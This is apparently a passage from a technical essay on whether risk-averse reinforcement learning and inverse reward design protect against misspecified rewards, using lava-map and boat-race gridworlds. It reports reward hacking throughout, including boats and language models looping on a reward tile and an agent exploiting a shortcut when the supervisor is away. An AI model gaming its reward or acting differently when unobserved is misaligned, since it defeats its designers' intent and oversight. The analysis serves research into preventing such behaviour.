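The robot on the lava map earns nothing for touching lava, which merely lies on a shorter path, but some proxies reward the wrong behavior directly. One of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds is a boat race that reproduces a fault in the reward of the video game CoastRunners. The boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track, and it earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The hidden performance function measures its progress around the track. The boat can collect as much reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by racing, but it then makes no progress. Both returns are equal and certain, so neither risk measure favors either behavior.

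Suppose that on another circular track, the boat gets a proxy reward of 120 for finishing the race. If it races, it crashes with probability 0.1 and gets 0. It can instead circle for points on a quiet stretch until time runs out, which gives it a certain 100. The true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise.

Trying to finish has a mean proxy return of 0.9 × 120 = 108 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 120² = 1,296. For α of at least 0.1, its CVaR is (α − 0.1) × 120/α = 120 − 12/α, which is less than the 100 from circling when α is below 12/20 = 0.6. With a variance penalty, trying to finish scores 108 − 1,296k, so the agent starts circling once k exceeds 8/1,296, or about 0.0062.

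| Objective | Try to finish | Circle | Choice | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 108 | 100 | Finish | 0.9 |
| CVaR at 0.7 | 102.86 | 100 | Finish | 0.9 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 96 | 100 | Circle | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | 100 | Circle | 0 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.005 | 101.52 | 100 | Finish | 0.9 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.01 | 95.04 | 100 | Circle | 0 |

Under the true reward, crashing and circling both score 0, so the boat can't do worse by racing, and a CVaR agent would never strictly prefer to circle. Under the proxy, it circles because circling guarantees 100 points that it would lose by crashing.

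Even with the true reward, an extreme variance penalty would make the agent choose certain failure over a 90% chance of success. The race would be worth 0.9 − 0.09k, which is negative once k exceeds 10.

### When caution leads to the loophole

The ledge and the race can share one formula. Suppose the intended behavior has a proxy return of g if it goes well and g − d if it goes badly, which happens with probability p. The loophole has a certain return of ℓ, somewhere between the two. For α of at least p, the CVaR of the intended behavior is g − pd/α, so a CVaR agent chooses the loophole whenever

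$$\alpha < \frac{pd}{g-\ell}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.1 × 46/5 = 0.92 for the ledge and 0.1 × 120/20 = 0.6 for the race. An agent with a variance penalty chooses the loophole whenever

$$k > \frac{g-pd-\ell}{p(1-p)d^2}.$$

Risk aversion over outcomes favors behavior with predictable proxy returns, and exploiting a loophole may be the most predictable option. This varies by case, and small changes to the ledge map are enough to change the result.

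If the robot fell only once in a hundred crossings, the CVaR threshold would drop from 0.92 to 0.092, and an agent with an α of 0.11 would stay on the ledge. If it fell in more than 5/46 of crossings, or about 10.9%, the ledge would have a lower mean than the lava route. A risk-neutral agent would then take the lava too, so caution would make no difference. If the lava cell were in the top corridor, a cautious agent would leave the ledge for the shorter corridor, which would be all dirt. It would get a guaranteed true return of 11, giving up only 0.4 points on average. A loophole can also be risky, and aversion to outcome risk may then keep the agent away from it.

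Loopholes may give steadier rewards than the intended task, because the task often involves something that can go wrong, while a loophole may only require repeating a simple action that always works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent in a tomato-watering gridworld that learned its reward function from 1,800 pairwise comparisons of trajectories. In many of these pairs, the preferred trajectory visited more cells with tomatoes. The learned function therefore rewarded the agent each time it entered such a cell, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each. The agent ended up staying in a single tomato cell.

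Language models can settle into similar loops. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text and trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on some of them. In the boat race, all four learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile. The visible reward of the two larger models levelled off at about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0. Sailing laps earns a hidden score of about 50. Before this training, the models had done badly on both measures, with no such gap between the two scores. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the task, sailed the laps.

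None of these models was designed to be risk-averse. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loops to poor exploration, because the models found the exploit at once and never tried a full lap. Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. In another gridworld, where a shortcut goes unpunished if the supervisor is away, they observed that GRPO reinforced the shortcut because it consistently scored better than more variable attempts. An agent that is still learning can therefore come to favor a steady loophole, even if it cares only about its mean reward. But researchers built these gridworlds to contain loopholes, so the results don't show how often real loopholes are steady.

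### Published gridworld tests

A limited search found no published gridworld test of a CVaR or variance-penalized agent whose reward function omits a harm or rewards exploiting a loophole. The closest test is the obstacle experiment by Chow and colleagues, in which the cost function included every obstacle but misplaced some of them by one cell.

Researchers have tested risk-averse agents on many gridworlds with a correct reward. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), agents with a smaller α took longer routes and entered fewer craters, which the reward penalized. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grid much like the ledge map. The reward is −1 for each step, +35 for reaching the goal and −35 for entering a red cell, and 8% of actions are random. A risk-averse agent on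 this grid has good reason to take a longer route away from the red cells, because the reward penalizes entering them.

In the puddle world of *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), one zone of a 12 × 12 grid has random rewards that on average equal the rewards outside it. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid the zone, and only an agent with a variance penalty learns to do so. The variance penalty would give the agent no reason to avoid a harmful zone where the reward was always the usual 0.

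Other experiments confirm that a risk-averse agent will accept a certain loss to avoid a gamble. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a strongly risk-averse robot that takes a loss of 6 rather than walk beside a cell with a penalty of 20. Gagne and Dayan placed an agent above a lava pit with a penalty of 15, between an exit worth 3 and an exit worth −2. At an α of 0.18, an agent that applied CVaR at every step, to values that were already CVaRs, went straight to the −2 exit. An agent that applied CVaR once, to the whole return from the start, kept heading for the better exit. The three cases above use this second method, so an agent that applied CVaR at every step might turn to a loophole sooner. In both experiments the reward was correct, so it did not understate the loss the agent accepted.

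Experiments with a wrong reward have not yet included an agent that is averse to outcome risk for comparison. The map above is modeled on the lava gridworld of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the only baseline agent plans directly on the proxy reward and is not averse to outcome risk. Their risk-averse agent is averse to uncertainty about the reward, including the reward for entering lava.

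In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) tested a method that gives less weight to uncertain rewards, using gridworlds where trap cells give a reward of 4 or 8 and the goal gives 10. On the largest grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in 100 episodes, or about 43 times per episode, so it must have returned to them repeatedly. None of the preprint's nine baselines maximizes CVaR or penalizes the variance of returns. The results need some caution because the preprint lists 274 trap visits for the new method on that grid in one table and 10 in another.

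The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Rainbow, one of the two algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained, already learns a probability distribution over returns but chooses actions by the mean. A researcher could make it choose by CVaR instead and add a small chance of a crash to the boat race.

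## How uncertainty about the reward makes an agent avoid unfamiliar states

The designer of the lava map overlooked lava rather than deciding it was harmless, and the maps on which she tested her reward function had none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design (IRD) to handle this kind of oversight. An IRD agent treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants and interprets that evidence in light of the environment where she tested the proxy.

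"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to encounter only lawns and dirt paths, so she tests it on those. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a more practical example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). A company that makes household robots might build a warehouse full of imitation homes and adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them. Once the robot leaves the warehouse, it should be unsure about the reward for anything the warehouse lacked. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a way to calculate how unsure it should be, and about what.

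### From the proxy to a posterior

IRD describes a trajectory (the sequence of states the robot passes through) by a list of features φ, such as the number of moves and the number of lava cells. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the return is the weighted sum $w^\top\phi$. On the lava map, the proxy's weight on lava is 0 and the true weight is −50.

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behavior with a high true return in the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's behavior when it optimizes the proxy $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$. If the true weights are $w^*$, the probability that the designer chooses this proxy is

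$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy reward. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best.

The agent knows the proxy and wants to infer the true weights, so it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

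The prior P(w) is the agent's probability for each reward function before it sees the proxy. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have chosen, using the behavior each would have produced. Without this term, a reward function that gave every behavior a high return would seem well supported whichever proxy the designer chose.

Suppose the training map has a dirt path and a grass path, and Alice can choose between two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it along the grass. She picks the dirt proxy. If she prefers dirt by 2 points and β = 1, she makes this choice with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she prefers grass by 2 points, the probability is about 0.12. An agent that started with even odds on these two preferences now assigns a probability of about 0.88 to her preferring dirt.

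### Why the weight on lava stays open

No trajectory on the training map touches lava, so the lava count is 0 in $\tilde\phi$ and in the behavior that any other proxy would have produced. The formula therefore multiplies the lava weight by 0 in both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$, so the weight does not affect how well a candidate explains Alice's choice.

Suppose the agent's prior gives probability 0.05 to a lava penalty of 50 and 0.95 to no penalty, independently of how Alice feels about grass. After seeing her proxy, the agent has learned a lot about how she feels about grass, but its probabilities for lava are still 0.05 and 0.95. The proxy's weight of 0 on lava is not evidence that she thinks lava is harmless, because a weight of −50 would have led to the same behavior in training.

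The agent's uncertainty about lava therefore comes entirely from its prior, which can include penalties that Alice could not have written into a proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), an extension of the method, notes that the set of true rewards the agent considers can differ from the set of proxies available to the designer.

The same reasoning applies to a proxy that relies on the wrong signal. If two sensors always give the same reading in training, only the sum of their weights affects the return of any training trajectory. The agent then can't tell whether Alice cares about the first sensor, the second or some mixture. When the sensors give different readings on a new kind of terrain, the candidate reward functions assign it different values.

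*Active Inverse Reward Design* lets the agent ask the designer which of several reward functions leads to the best behavior in a training environment, but her answers give no information about terrain missing from that environment. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore had the agent ask about batches of environments that it met after training. In one simulation, where each batch introduced new features, the agent needed about 40 Bayesian updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, which people would find harder.

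Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is usually impossible because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each proxy that Alice might have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a finite sample of proxies. The second uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats this behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers which reward functions would explain the demonstrations. With either approximation, the training map still contains no lava, so the agent remains uncertain about the lava weight.

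### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The agent still has to turn its posterior into a choice of route. It draws a set of reward functions $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and chooses the trajectory ξ whose return is highest under the least favorable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

A second version takes the minimum separately at each time step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\,\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

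Suppose a route crosses one mud cell and one ice cell. One sampled reward function subtracts 10 for mud and nothing for ice, and another does the reverse. The first rule subtracts 10 for the route, because no single sample penalizes both cells. The second rule subtracts 20, because it uses the worst sample for each cell. The second rule is more pessimistic, but it gives every state a fixed reward, so an ordinary MDP planner can handle it.

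In preliminary tests, the second rule was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this has to do with sampling. An agent that takes the minimum at each step needs only one sample with a low value for lava and perhaps another with a low value for ice, whereas an agent that takes the minimum over the whole trajectory needs a single sample that has the worst value for every terrain.

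The minimum over N equally weighted samples is their CVaR at any α of 1/N or less. Taking the minimum makes the agent extremely averse to reward uncertainty, but only to the uncertainty that its samples contain. If the lava penalty has probability 0.05, ten independent samples all miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The agent then drives through the lava as if there were no chance of a penalty. With 100 samples, the probability of missing the penalty is about 0.006.

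### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on gridworlds they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Under the true reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognize all four kinds of terrain, including lava, but Alice had designed her proxy on a map without lava. In the conflicting-sensor condition, the robot had two sensors that agreed on dirt, grass and targets. On lava, one sensor reported grass and the other a target, so a proxy that relied on the second sensor rewarded lava as if it were a target.

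The hidden-terrain condition was more realistic, since the robot had no indicator for any terrain. It observed each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she forgot that lava might exist. In one variant, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned a reward to each label. In both variants, the proxy reward for a lava cell was arbitrary.

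In both of the simpler conditions, IRD agents entered lava less often than the literal agent, which planned on the proxy alone. The linear variant of hidden terrain gave similar results. With the classifier, all the agents did worse. The literal agent often entered lava because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. The IRD agent had to reason about terrain the classifier had already labeled, which made it harder to find a reward function that explained Alice's choice and to recognize what remained uncertain.

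The experiment is good evidence that inverse reward design (IRD) improves on literal planning in a small gridworld. But the IRD agent has a posterior over reward functions and also plans for the worst case, while the literal agent does neither, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributes. It also does not test aversion to outcome risk, because none of its agents have it.

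Adding an agent that is averse to outcome risk to Lavaland might not have told us much. The planner chooses a whole trajectory in advance, and the robot's movement is described without any randomness. If every move succeeds, this agent chooses the same route as the literal agent, by the earlier argument about deterministic environments. An informative test needs a map where some outcomes depend on chance, as in the ledge example.

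Liampas separated the posterior from the planning rule by giving two planners the same posterior on 12 × 12 gridworlds. One planner maximized the mean reward. The other was cautious and had several variants, the best of which subtracted the variance across sampled rewards from the mean in each state. While the agent was still unsure of the reward, the cautious planner chose routes with lower variance, as its penalty would suggest, but earned much less true reward. The difference disappeared once the agent was nearly sure. Liampas measured variance and lost reward but not visits to harmful cells, so the results are better evidence of the reward lost to caution than of the harm caution prevents.

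Liampas also warns that a very heavy variance penalty could make an agent choose a harmful action with a certain reward over a useful action with an uncertain one. An extreme variance penalty made the racing boat prefer certain failure for the same reason, and applying the penalty to uncertainty about the reward does not solve this problem.

### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

In the shortcut example, an agent that maximized its mean return over the posterior behaved as if it had a single reward function. If φ(π) is the average of the features under a policy π, the reason is that

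$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top\phi(\pi)\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[w]\big)^\top\phi(\pi).$$

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.05 to a lava penalty of 50 therefore behaves the same as one that is certain the penalty is 2.5, if neither can learn more about the reward on the way.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses IRD's model of the designer. The designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the agent combines them into one posterior and plans with its mean. The posterior pools evidence from these reward functions but does not make the agent cautious where that evidence leaves the reward uncertain.

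On the lava map, the agent's choice of route depends on its planning rule. Suppose the wall is back across the ledge, and the penalty for lava is 50 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The lava route then returns −39 with probability p and 11 otherwise, while the dirt route always returns 7. The mean return of the lava route is 11 − 50p, so a neutral agent takes the dirt route only if p exceeds 4/50 = 0.08.

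An agent that applies CVaR to the posterior averages over the worst share α of its candidates. For p up to α, the lava route has a CVaR of

$$\frac{p\times(-39)+(\alpha-p)\times 11}{\alpha} = 11-\frac{50p}{\alpha},$$

which is below 7 when p exceeds 0.08α. For p above α, the CVaR is −39, so the agent takes the detour in that case too. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.008. A one in a hundred suspicion that lava is harmful is enough to send this agent along the dirt, while the neutral agent ignores anything up to eight in a hundred.

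A larger possible penalty lowers both thresholds. If the penalty is C, the neutral agent takes the detour when p is above 4/C, and the CVaR agent takes it when p is above 4α/C. With a penalty of 1,000, the neutral agent would take the detour at any p above 0.004. Uncertainty can therefore protect even a neutral agent if the possible penalty is large enough to make the detour better on average.

### Four agents on the ledge map

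With the ledge open again, the robot can take a route where the outcome depends on chance or one where it doesn't know what the designer wants. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) distinguish aversion to these two kinds of uncertainty by when the agent applies its risk attitude. Their agent has a probability distribution over MDPs. If it is averse to chance, it applies its risk attitude to the returns within each MDP, then averages the results over the MDPs. If it is averse to its own ignorance, it first takes the mean return in each MDP, then applies its risk attitude across the MDPs.

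Their main examples use an exponential utility function to express the risk attitude, but CVaR can express it too. In the table, all four agents have the same posterior, with p = 0.05, and those averse to chance, to uncertainty about the reward, or to both use CVaR at α = 0.1. The agent averse to both applies CVaR once, to the distribution of returns over chance and candidate rewards together.

| Agent | Ledge | Lava | Dirt | Choice | Mean true return if lava costs 50 | Mean true return if lava is harmless |
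|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7 | Ledge | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Averse to outcome risk only | −30 | 8.5 | 7 | Lava | −39 | 11 |
| Averse to reward uncertainty only | 11.4 | −14 | 7 | Ledge | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Averse to both | −30 | −14 | 7 | Dirt | 7 | 7 |

The agent that is averse only to outcome risk drives through the lava even though its posterior gives some probability to lava being harmful. Averaging over that posterior lowers the value of the lava route only from 11 to 8.5. This does keep the agent on the ledge for more values of α, since it switches to the lava only below 0.61, while a CVaR agent without a posterior switched below 0.92. But when it leaves the ledge it still chooses the lava, and it would prefer the dirt only if p were above 0.08.

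Aversion to reward uncertainty doesn't change the agent's choice if the agent is willing to use the ledge, because the ledge is worth 11.4 whether or not lava is harmful. It matters once something else rules out the ledge, such as a wall or the agent's aversion to the risk of falling. An agent averse to both reward uncertainty and the risk of falling then chooses the dirt, where its mean return is 4.4 points lower than on the ledge. Whether that loss is too large depends on how much the designer minds a one in ten chance of a fall.

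An agent that is mildly averse to both can still enter the lava if it thinks the harm is unlikely. At p = 0.05, the agent in the last row takes the ledge when α is above about 0.51 and the dirt when α is lower, so it never enters the lava. At p = 0.02, it drives through the lava for any α between 0.25 and 0.72. Within that range, it is cautious enough to avoid the fall but gives too little weight to the possible penalty.

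### Where to put the zero

Whether the agent chooses the dirt depends on how it represents its candidate rewards. Suppose it replaces the possible penalty of 50 for entering lava with a possible bonus of 50 for staying out of it. Under either candidate, the difference between any two routes is the same as before, so the designer's preferences have not changed. But with the ledge closed, an agent that plans for the worst case now chooses the lava instead of the dirt.

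| Way of writing the doubt | Lava route if lava is harmless / harmful | Dirt route if lava is harmless / harmful | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible penalty for entering | 11 / −39 | 7 / 7 | Dirt |
| Possible bonus for staying out | 11 / 11 | 7 / 57 | Lava |

In the second row, the worst outcome is 11 on the lava route and 7 on the dirt route. CVaR at 0.1 gives the same answer because the bonus is outside the worst tenth of outcomes.

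Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general problem. Adding a constant to the features of every trajectory changes all returns under a given candidate reward by the same amount, but that amount differs between candidates. An agent that maximizes the mean return is unaffected, since every trajectory's mean changes equally. A worst-case agent may be comparing one route's return under one candidate with another route's return under a different candidate, and the constant can reverse that comparison. The agent's choice of route can therefore depend on where a feature's zero is set, which is usually arbitrary.

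They conclude that rewards need a reference point. Under each candidate reward, the agent can subtract the return of some reference behavior, which cancels the constant. With the dirt route as the reference, dirt scores 0 under both candidates, and lava scores 4 if it is harmless and −46 if it is harmful. The agent takes the dirt, whether it started with the penalty or the bonus.

However, the choice of reference can also decide the outcome. With the lava route as the reference, lava scores 0 under both candidate rewards, while dirt scores −4 if lava is harmless and 46 if lava is harmful. The worst case for dirt is now −4, so the agent takes the lava route. A worst-case agent leaves its reference behavior only for something better under every candidate, which protects the designer only if the reference behavior is acceptable to her.

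Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first sets the features of the starting state to zero, so every candidate reward gives that state the same value. An agent that is very unsure which candidate is right then tends to stay where it is. The second is the agent's average features in training, which makes the agent fall back on behavior that resembles its training.

The third compares a trajectory with all the other trajectories available. For each candidate $w_i$, the agent subtracts

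$$c_i = \log\int_{\xi}\exp\big(w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi,$$

which is large when the candidate offers high returns in general. A trajectory then scores well only if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate. If the lava and dirt routes are the only trajectories, lava scores about −0.02 when it is harmless and −46 when it is harmful, while dirt scores about −4.02 and 0. The agent takes the dirt, and writing the penalty as a bonus does not change these scores.

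In a preliminary comparison, the training features worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so that a route like those in training was usually available. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. On the lava map, a reference from training would work well because it contains no lava.

### An adjustable form of the same caution

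Planning for the single worst candidate leaves nothing to adjust except the number of samples. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed an objective that lets the designer set the degree of caution. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big],$$

where ρ(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R. Both the mean and the CVaR run over the agent's distribution of reward functions, which might come from IRD or from demonstrations. At λ = 1 the agent plans with the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst share α of the candidates. (Brown and colleagues number the levels the other way, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) If the MDP is finite and the agent knows its transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best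 policy efficiently.

Since ρ(π, R) is already an average over chance, BROIL is averse to reward uncertainty only, like the third agent in the table above. On the map without the ledge, a BROIL agent takes the detour when

$$p > \frac{0.08}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)/\alpha}$$

for p up to α. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.08 for λ = 1, about 0.015 for λ = 0.5 and 0.008 for λ = 0. Giving equal weight to the mean and the CVaR therefore makes the agent nearly as cautious as the CVaR alone.

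Brown and colleagues also offer a version that replaces ρ(π, R) with ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R), where π_E is the policy of an expert who demonstrated the task. The agent then tries to avoid doing much worse than the expert under any plausible reward. The expert's return also serves as a reference point, because a constant that one candidate reward adds to every policy's return cancels in the subtraction.

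Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to tasks with continuous states and unknown transitions. The agent scores each trial run under every sampled reward function. For the CVaR part of the objective, it improves its policy only for the reward functions under which the policy currently does worst. They note that most earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning took a single reward function as given and guarded only against chance in the transitions. In the table's terms, most of that work studied agents averse only to outcome risk.

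### Caution without a prior

BROIL and IRD both need a distribution over reward functions, and an IRD agent avoids lava only because its prior allows for a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent that similarly avoids unfamiliar states but doesn't need a prior. The agent has a proxy reward and a reference policy whose behavior is already known. It considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and plans for the worst of them.

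To keep the candidates comparable, Liu and colleagues give them all the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The shared mean works as a reference point, because every candidate then agrees on the value of the reference policy. If that mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the proxy has the same scaling, the worst-case return of a policy π is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}.$$

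One can think of each candidate as part proxy and part unknown. The first term is the share of the return that the correlation guarantees, and the second is the most the unknown part could lower the return. When r = 1, there is no unknown part, so the agent maximizes the proxy.

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. Suppose the agent spends a tenth of its time in some state and divides the rest as the reference policy does. If the reference policy spends a hundredth of its time in that state, χ² is about 0.8. If it spends a thousandth, χ² is about 9.8. If it never goes there, χ² is infinite, because nothing restricts the reward that a candidate reward function can assign to a state the reference policy never visits. The worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent should stay away, even if no one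 anticipated a specific hazard such as lava.

In practice, the agent has to estimate how familiar each state is, and Liu and colleagues train a neural network to do so. They compared their agent with an earlier method that similarly penalizes departures from the reference policy. Policies from the earlier method still visited states that the reference policy never did, because the network had not been trained enough to recognize them. More training reduced these visits significantly. In two of the five test environments, simulations of a pandemic and of controlling a patient's blood glucose, the network detected no unvisited states, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed some rare ones.

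## When aversion to risky outcomes does limit the harm

A risk-averse agent with a single misspecified reward function sometimes avoids behavior that would harm the designer, because that behavior also happens to have risky outcomes. Some methods with similar names do protect against errors in the reward, but they work by varying the reward function itself.

### A loophole that is also dangerous

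Suppose the ledge on the lava map is closed again, so that only the lava route and the dirt route remain. Suppose also that the lava corridor has a loose edge, where the robot falls with probability 0.05 before it reaches the lava. A fall ends the episode, and the proxy correctly penalizes it, giving a total return of −30.

The lava route now has a mean proxy return of 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8.95. This still beats the dirt route's 7, so a risk-neutral agent takes it, and the designer gets a mean true return of 0.95 × (−39) + 0.05 × (−30) = −38.55. For α of at least 0.05, the CVaR of the lava route is

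$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 11-\frac{0.05\times 41}{\alpha} = 11-\frac{2.05}{\alpha},$$

which is below 7 once α is below about 0.51. An agent with α = 0.5 takes the dirt, and the designer gets 7. A variance penalty has the same effect once k exceeds about 0.024.

Here, risk aversion has prevented all of the harm from lava, even though the agent's reward function omits lava. But the agent takes the detour to avoid the fall, and would do so even if lava were harmless. If a handrail were added, the lava route would again return 11 for certain, and the agent would go back to it at every α and every k.

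The agent may also find its own way to remove the risk. Suppose it can creep past the loose edge, which takes three extra moves and never leads to a fall. Creeping through the corridor gives a guaranteed proxy return of 8. A risk-neutral agent still hurries, because the expected proxy return is higher, at 8.95. A CVaR agent prefers to creep once α is below about 0.68, and it never takes the dirt, where the proxy return is only 7. When it creeps, it still drives into the lava, and its true return is −42.

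Risk aversion also changes the agent's choice only for a limited range of fall probabilities. If the robot falls with probability q, the mean return of the lava route is 11 − 41q, so even a risk-neutral agent takes the dirt once q is above 4/41, or about 0.098. An agent with α = 0.1 takes the dirt once q is above about 0.01. If q is lower than that, both agents drive through the lava.

A designer can sometimes create the risk on purpose. She may be able to recognize a harm afterwards that she didn't foresee, for example from the robot's scorched wheels. Suppose the corridor has no loose edge, and she inspects a random share q of the runs and subtracts 20 from the robot's reward whenever she finds damage. A risk-neutral agent takes the dirt only if 20q is more than 4, so she has to inspect more than one run in five. An agent with α = 0.1 takes the dirt if 20q/0.1 is more than 4, so she only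 has to inspect just over one run in fifty.

Risk aversion limits the harm only if the agent knows that she inspects some runs but not which ones, and only if the harm leaves traces. The fines also partly repair the proxy, because the return now depends on whether the robot was damaged. Risk aversion can multiply the effect of that repair by up to 1/α, but only if she sometimes notices the damage. It doesn't help with a loophole that gives steady reward and that nobody inspects, such as the boat circling for points.

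### Counting doubt about the reward as risk

The return may be uncertain partly because the agent doesn't know the reward function. CVaR of such a return accounts for both randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the reward function, so ordinary risk aversion seems to protect against a wrong reward in this case.

The agent that Rigter and colleagues studied counts both in this way, but its ignorance concerns only the transitions. Their example is a taxi service that doesn't know how busy each road is on a given day and can't predict the traffic lights. The worst journeys combine a busy road with a run of red lights. To plan for both, the agent uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state s comes with the history h of everything the agent has seen so far. The history determines the posterior over transition functions T, and the probability of the next state s′ is an average over that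 posterior:

$$T^{+}\big((s,h),a,s'\big)=\int T(s,a,s')\,P(T\mid h)\,dT.$$

After a few delays on one road, the agent therefore expects more delays there.

One of their experiments, a betting game, shows what goes wrong if an agent replaces its uncertainty with an average too early. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, winning or losing its stake. It does not know the probability of winning, but its prior for that probability has a mean of 10/11. If the agent treated that mean as the true probability, it would put the chance of six straight losses at (1/11)⁶, or about one in 1.8 million. The chance is about 1.9% under the full prior, because an agent that loses the first round is probably in a game with poor odds, where further losses are likely.

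Rigter and colleagues ran each agent for 2,000 games. One agent planned with the average probability of winning and optimized CVaR at α = 0.03. It finished with 15.72 on average but lost everything in the worst 3% of its games. Their own agent used the same α but planned with the full prior over the probability of winning. It finished with almost exactly 10 every time, so it must have bet almost nothing. An agent that maximized the mean finished with 59.36 on average and also lost everything in the worst 3% of its games.

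The agent's prior would also have to include the lava penalty to protect the designer of the lava map. Here too, the agent must not average over its uncertainty before applying risk aversion. If it gives the penalty a 5% probability and α = 0.1, it takes the dirt route when it treats the penalty as a hidden fact, settled before the episode starts. If it instead puts the average penalty into its reward function, it takes the lava route at every α.

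Averaging the transitions in the formula above does not cause this problem. The agent updates the average after every step, so each history keeps its correct probability, and when the reward is known, the history determines the return. If the agent never observes the reward, two candidate rewards can give different returns for the same history, and averaging them removes that difference.

An agent that counts both kinds of uncertainty can also respond to dangers that are too small to matter separately. Suppose the lava route has a 2% chance of a fall, and the agent assigns a 2% probability to lava being harmful. At α = 0.3, the route has a CVaR of about 8.3 if the agent counts only the fall and about 7.7 if it counts only the chance that lava is harmful. Both are above the dirt route's 7, so in either case the agent would take the lava route. If it counts both, the CVaR is 5, and it takes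 the dirt route.

This agent belongs with those that are averse to reward uncertainty, because it no longer measures its return with one fixed reward function. It is therefore not an exception to the claim about outcome risk.

### Penalties on the policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms penalize some feature of the policy itself. One common choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions and keeps it from settling on one action too early. Another is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀,

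$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus lead to the same policy.

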